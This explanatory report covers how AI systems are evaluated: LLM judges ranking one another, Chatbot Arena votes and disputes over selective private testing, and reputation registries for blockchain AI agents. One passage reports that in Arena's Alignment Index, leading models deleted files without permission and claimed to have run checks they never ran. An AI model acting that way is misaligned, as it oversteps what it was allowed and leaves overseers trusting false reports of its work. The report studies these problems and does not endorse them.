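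How well peer prediction works also varies by subject. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy in each domain and found correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. All these questions had known answers, so the method can fail even when a correct answer exists. It did best in subjects that involve structured reasoning, where operators can also most often check answers by other means.

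When there is no answer key, researchers often use human preferences instead. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank one another's anonymous answers, including their own. They combined the rankings by looking for the order that disagrees with the fewest pairwise verdicts. The models tended to favour themselves. On a general set of questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.0, while the others gave it 3.9. Leaving out the self-rankings changed the combined ranking only slightly, because each model had only one of the six votes on itself.

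The combined rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, for both GPQA and creative writing. There were only six models, so a few swaps would change these figures a lot.

GPQA has an answer key, so the models can also be ranked by accuracy. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the human votes, while the models' ranking of one another had a correlation of 0.91. Given those two figures, the correlation between the two rankings can't be higher than about 0.68, so the models' ranking of one another matched the human votes more closely than it could have matched accuracy. The six models were similar in strength, and some of the differences in accuracy were probably chance. Gao and colleagues count agreement with human votes as success, but an operator who needs correct answers should not use that measure.

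Judges' own mistakes also distort the grades they give. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrate more accurate ones.

AI systems judge one another less reliably without reference answers, especially in specialist subjects, as *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found with questions about a type of solar cell. When one of its judges, Qwen3-14B, had reference answers, its ranking of six systems had a correlation of 0.73 with their true order. Without them, the correlation was 0.07, and the system it ranked first was right 4.2% of the time.

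## Public votes and marketplace ratings of AI systems

Anyone can rate AI models on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, and now Arena), the voting site that several studies of AI judges use as their reference. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site shows the models' names after the vote.

The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and scale its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes that aren't ties.

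The leads at the top are much smaller. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the main text ranking with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1501 in the last week of November 2026. With that gap, voters should prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time. In June, Arena reported more than ten million monthly users and 82 million votes. With that many votes, it is possible to show that even a small difference is real.

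### What voters can judge

Voters write their own prompts, so developers can't simply memorise the test. How well voters can judge the replies depends on the task. Someone who asked for a web page can test its buttons, and someone who asked for a joke knows whether they laughed. But people often ask about tenancy law because they don't know it, so they can hardly tell which of two confident replies is right.

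Voters also respond to length and layout. Arena can correct for this by adding terms to its model for differences in style, such as the number of words or headings, a method it calls *style control*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a similar correction for a bias towards the reply on the left. This bias is easy to remove if the models are assigned to sides at random. Length is harder to correct for, because a model may write long replies because it answers the question more fully, and style control could then take away credit it deserves. Style control also doesn't measure whether a short, plain reply is true.

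In July 2026, Arena began to measure correctness directly. A program extracted more than two million checkable claims from replies in about 170,000 comparisons. AI agents searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena adjusted these estimates using claims with known answers. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of claims were true and replies averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim replies would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in the worst replies, so the real share should be lower.

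A model's popularity had only a weak positive correlation with the accuracy of its claims, and most of the top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. Voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate.

Arena now offers a ranking, off by default, that gives votes a weight of 75% and accuracy 25%. To judge accuracy, it compares replies by the average probability that their claims are true. A reply with 19 trivial truths and one dangerous falsehood would therefore beat one with nine truths and one harmless error on accuracy. AI systems check the claims by reading the web, so they may accept a falsehood that many websites repeat.

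The log of an AI agent's actions can show problems that are not visible in its final message. For its Alignment Index of October 2026, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they never ran. A voter who read only the final message would have no reason to doubt such a claim.

Turning logs into scores still takes judgement. Until October 2026, one of Arena's scores measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed earned no credit. Arena then began counting failures per command instead. It also began using an AI judge to recognise failures, replacing fixed rules that had sometimes flagged correct tests.

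### Choosing which scores to publish

A company that tests many versions of a model in private can choose to publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in a single month before releasing Llama 4. They argue that this practice inflates scores and favours a few large companies.

If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, the highest score among them will on average be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. The standard error is about five points for a model with around 4,000 votes, so the company gains roughly ten points. In its reply to the paper, Arena put the gain at around 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which fits this calculation.

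In Singh and colleagues' simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points. A gain that large requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than sampling error produces after thousands of votes. Arena objects that the simulation's spread was chosen arbitrarily. If versions really do differ that much, most of the winner's lead is deserved, as long as the company releases that version.

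The leaderboard listed a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators acknowledged this and said Meta should have made it clearer. They also added the public version to the site.

Another dispute concerns a model that scored 1069 and 1054 when the researchers submitted it twice. Arena replies that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can benefit from such noise by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score. With intervals this wide, it would gain about seven points on average.

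Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 30% combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% in an experiment, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of voters. The experiment shows that such data helps with prompts of this kind, but it doesn't measure how many points the data adds on the leaderboard.

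Both sides have something at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors disclose that they worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. Arena is now a business with annualized revenue of about $100 million.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private result and limit each company to, for example, three private tests at a time. LMArena adopted neither proposal in its September 2025 policy. It confirmed that all companies may test several versions and promised a public list of retired models. It also introduced a "preliminary" label for models tested before release, which stays until they have collected enough new votes. Arena's April 2026 policy still allows private tests.

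Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and those votes stay in the pool, adding 3,000 more halves the error and adding 27,000 reduces it to about one point. Fresh votes don't remove an advantage that comes from training on the site's data.

### A public registry for AI agents

AI agents have started to buy services from one another, often for about a cent at a time, and the buyer may know nothing about the seller. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for sharing information about agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single operator controls. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores clients' ratings. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such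 as running the task again.

*AgentValve*, a paper from October 2026 described below, reports more than 550,000 registered agents in blockchain-based AI markets, but registration shows little about whether an agent works. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a June 2026 study of three blockchains, found that only 3% to 15% of registered agents had a valid description that listed at least one service. The study, which covers the period up to 13 May, found no Validation Registry operating on any of the three blockchains by that date, so buyers there had to rely on ratings.

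An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but any other account can, even if it has never used the agent. A rating is a number with optional labels, and there is no common scale. Some clients who used the label "review" apparently rated out of five and others out of 100, so a 4 could be a high rating or a very low one. Several hundred ratings on the Base blockchain were revenue figures.

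To find reviewers who might be one person with many accounts, the researchers traced the first money each reviewer received back to its source. They flagged reviewers whose funding started from the same account, even if those reviewers were active on different blockchains. A shared funder isn't proof of cheating, because an exchange may send many unrelated customers their first money from one account. But reviewers within the largest groups also behaved alike, working through long lists of agents and leaving the same scores and labels. A careful cheat could avoid detection by funding each account from a different source.

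| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings with no evidence of payment or a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

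Among agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by nine on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged reviewers did not always inflate scores.

Most agents have so few ratings that one more can change their standing. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and buyers trust agents with an average of at least 90. An agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* needs

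*n* × (90 − *m*) ÷ (100 − 90)

perfect ratings to get there, rounded up. With two ratings that average 86, the formula gives 0.8, so a single perfect rating is enough and lifts the average to 90.7. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one. The actual registry doesn't even limit ratings to 100. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that to zero.

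The last two rows of the table show how little evidence of payment there is behind the ratings. Even on Base, where proofs of payment were most common, only 0.6% of ratings included one. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever paid anyone using the type of payment that agents there normally use.

### Making false ratings expensive

Among other changes, the study recommends replacing the average with a median, so that one extreme rating can't move a score far. A median would do little against fake accounts, because rated agents on Base have only 4.3 ratings on average, and five fake ratings, which cost about 1.4 cents, would usually be a majority. The study therefore also recommends linking ratings to payments or tasks, charging more for influence, and limiting the total influence of accounts with the same funder.

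*Anduin* (November 2026) uses payments instead of ratings. Its data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made on 16 blockchains over 157 days. The strict version of its score, maximum flow, passes a buyer's trust through shared customers but often produces ties, so *Anduin* adds two looser versions.

Suppose a buyer has paid a familiar seller $4. Another customer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one, and a second customer has paid $1 to each. In the strict version, the two customers share the buyer's $4, so the new seller scores 4. The second version gives each customer a separate copy of the $4. The first customer can pass on 4 and the second can pass on 1, so the new seller scores 5. The third version pools the two copies, and the first customer has paid enough to pass on the full $8, so the new seller scores 8.

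The researchers tested these methods on 813 buyers who later tried a new seller. They recorded how often each method had ranked that seller first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated what a cheat would have to spend to get a useless seller into first place, or the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

| Method | Ranked the chosen seller first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
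| Count all of a seller's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count customers who share a familiar seller with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Trust flow, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Trust flow, separate copies | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Trust flow, pooled copies | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The pooled version predicted choices almost as well as counting shared customers and was 23 times as expensive to cheat. The cost, $8,259, was 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. But a cheat could target the biggest buyer alone for $291, about 2% of that buyer's spending. The cheat would be buying real services from honest sellers, so the true cost is lower if those services are useful to the cheat.

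A theorem guarantees that a cheat's score can't exceed what the cheat has paid to honest sellers. It assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the cheat's own seller, so it doesn't cover a seller who provides good service for a while and then stops.

Payments also don't show whether a service was good. About half of the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment. Some of those buyers may have been disappointed and never returned, but their payments still count as trust. When the researchers instead counted the separate days on which a buyer paid a seller, the pooled version ranked the right seller first for 25.5% of buyers, perhaps because repeat purchases are a better sign of satisfaction.

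*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much buyers can lose. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, starting from a few trusted accounts, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The payment reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback, and a complaint uses it up permanently. If honest agents have extended a total of 20 units to a group of cheats, the group can have at most 20 units of honest buyers' money at risk at once, however many fake accounts it creates. Approving a typical payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a $50 purchase but is 4 to 21 times the median payment of one cent in *Anduin*'s data.

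### Recording how someone checked the work

The payment-based remedies make lying more expensive, but they don't test the work. Proof of payment is an external check that a sale took place, but an agent that sells confident but wrong answers can still have many paying customers. The Validation Registry would add evidence about the work if people used it and the validators were competent.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes recording how each task was checked and how strong the check was. An automated scan for known faults ranks below running the code on tests, which ranks below an expert's attempt to break it. Each agent has a separate record for each kind of work, and stronger and more recent checks count for more.

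In one example, a client needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate on automated tests, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security audits. A newer agent has completed 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A client who saw a single overall score for each agent would probably choose the first, while one who saw separate records for debugging and security audits would choose the second. Choosing the second seems right, although its success rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points because it is based on only 30 audits.

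Chishti and colleagues propose a design but report no experiment. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure the strength of a check and that reviewers could collude with agents. They suggest assigning reviewers at random and tracking the reviewers' own reliability, which requires some way of judging the reviewers too.

### When the model behind a name changes

An agent's owner can replace the model that does the work while keeping the agent's name and ratings. Under ERC-8004, the owner can also change the agent's description or transfer its identity to someone else, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation along with the name.

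Suppose an agent has 200 ratings with an average of 95, and its owner switches to a cheaper model whose work deserves 60. The average stays above 90 until the 34th customer of the new model has rated it. A score based on only the latest 20 ratings would fall below 90 after three new ones, but it would also be noisier and easier to fake. *Anduin* has a similar problem, because its main tests count payments from the past 90 days. Chishti and colleagues give recent work more weight, but their basic record of a task has no field for the model that did it.

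Arena deals with this partly by listing versions separately. Its entries often include a date or a reasoning setting, and it has listed the same image model more than once because different companies were running it. In July 2026, Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier set of rules, required outside services to keep the listed version unchanged. A company that offers a model on the site before its public release must now confirm in writing that the released version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the versions differ.

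A company's written promise is weak evidence of which model it runs on its own computers. If the model's files are public, anyone can compare them. Otherwise, an outsider can repeat a fixed set of prompts and look for changes, though a model's replies also vary by chance. Secure hardware that certifies which program it ran provides stronger evidence, and the Validation Registry is meant to support this method among others.

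A new version often resembles the old one, so an operator could carry over the old ratings with less weight rather than discard them. If the 200 old ratings counted as only ten, the cheaper model's score would fall below 90 after two ratings. But the operator has to know that the model has changed, and an owner who has switched to a cheaper one has good reason to hide it.
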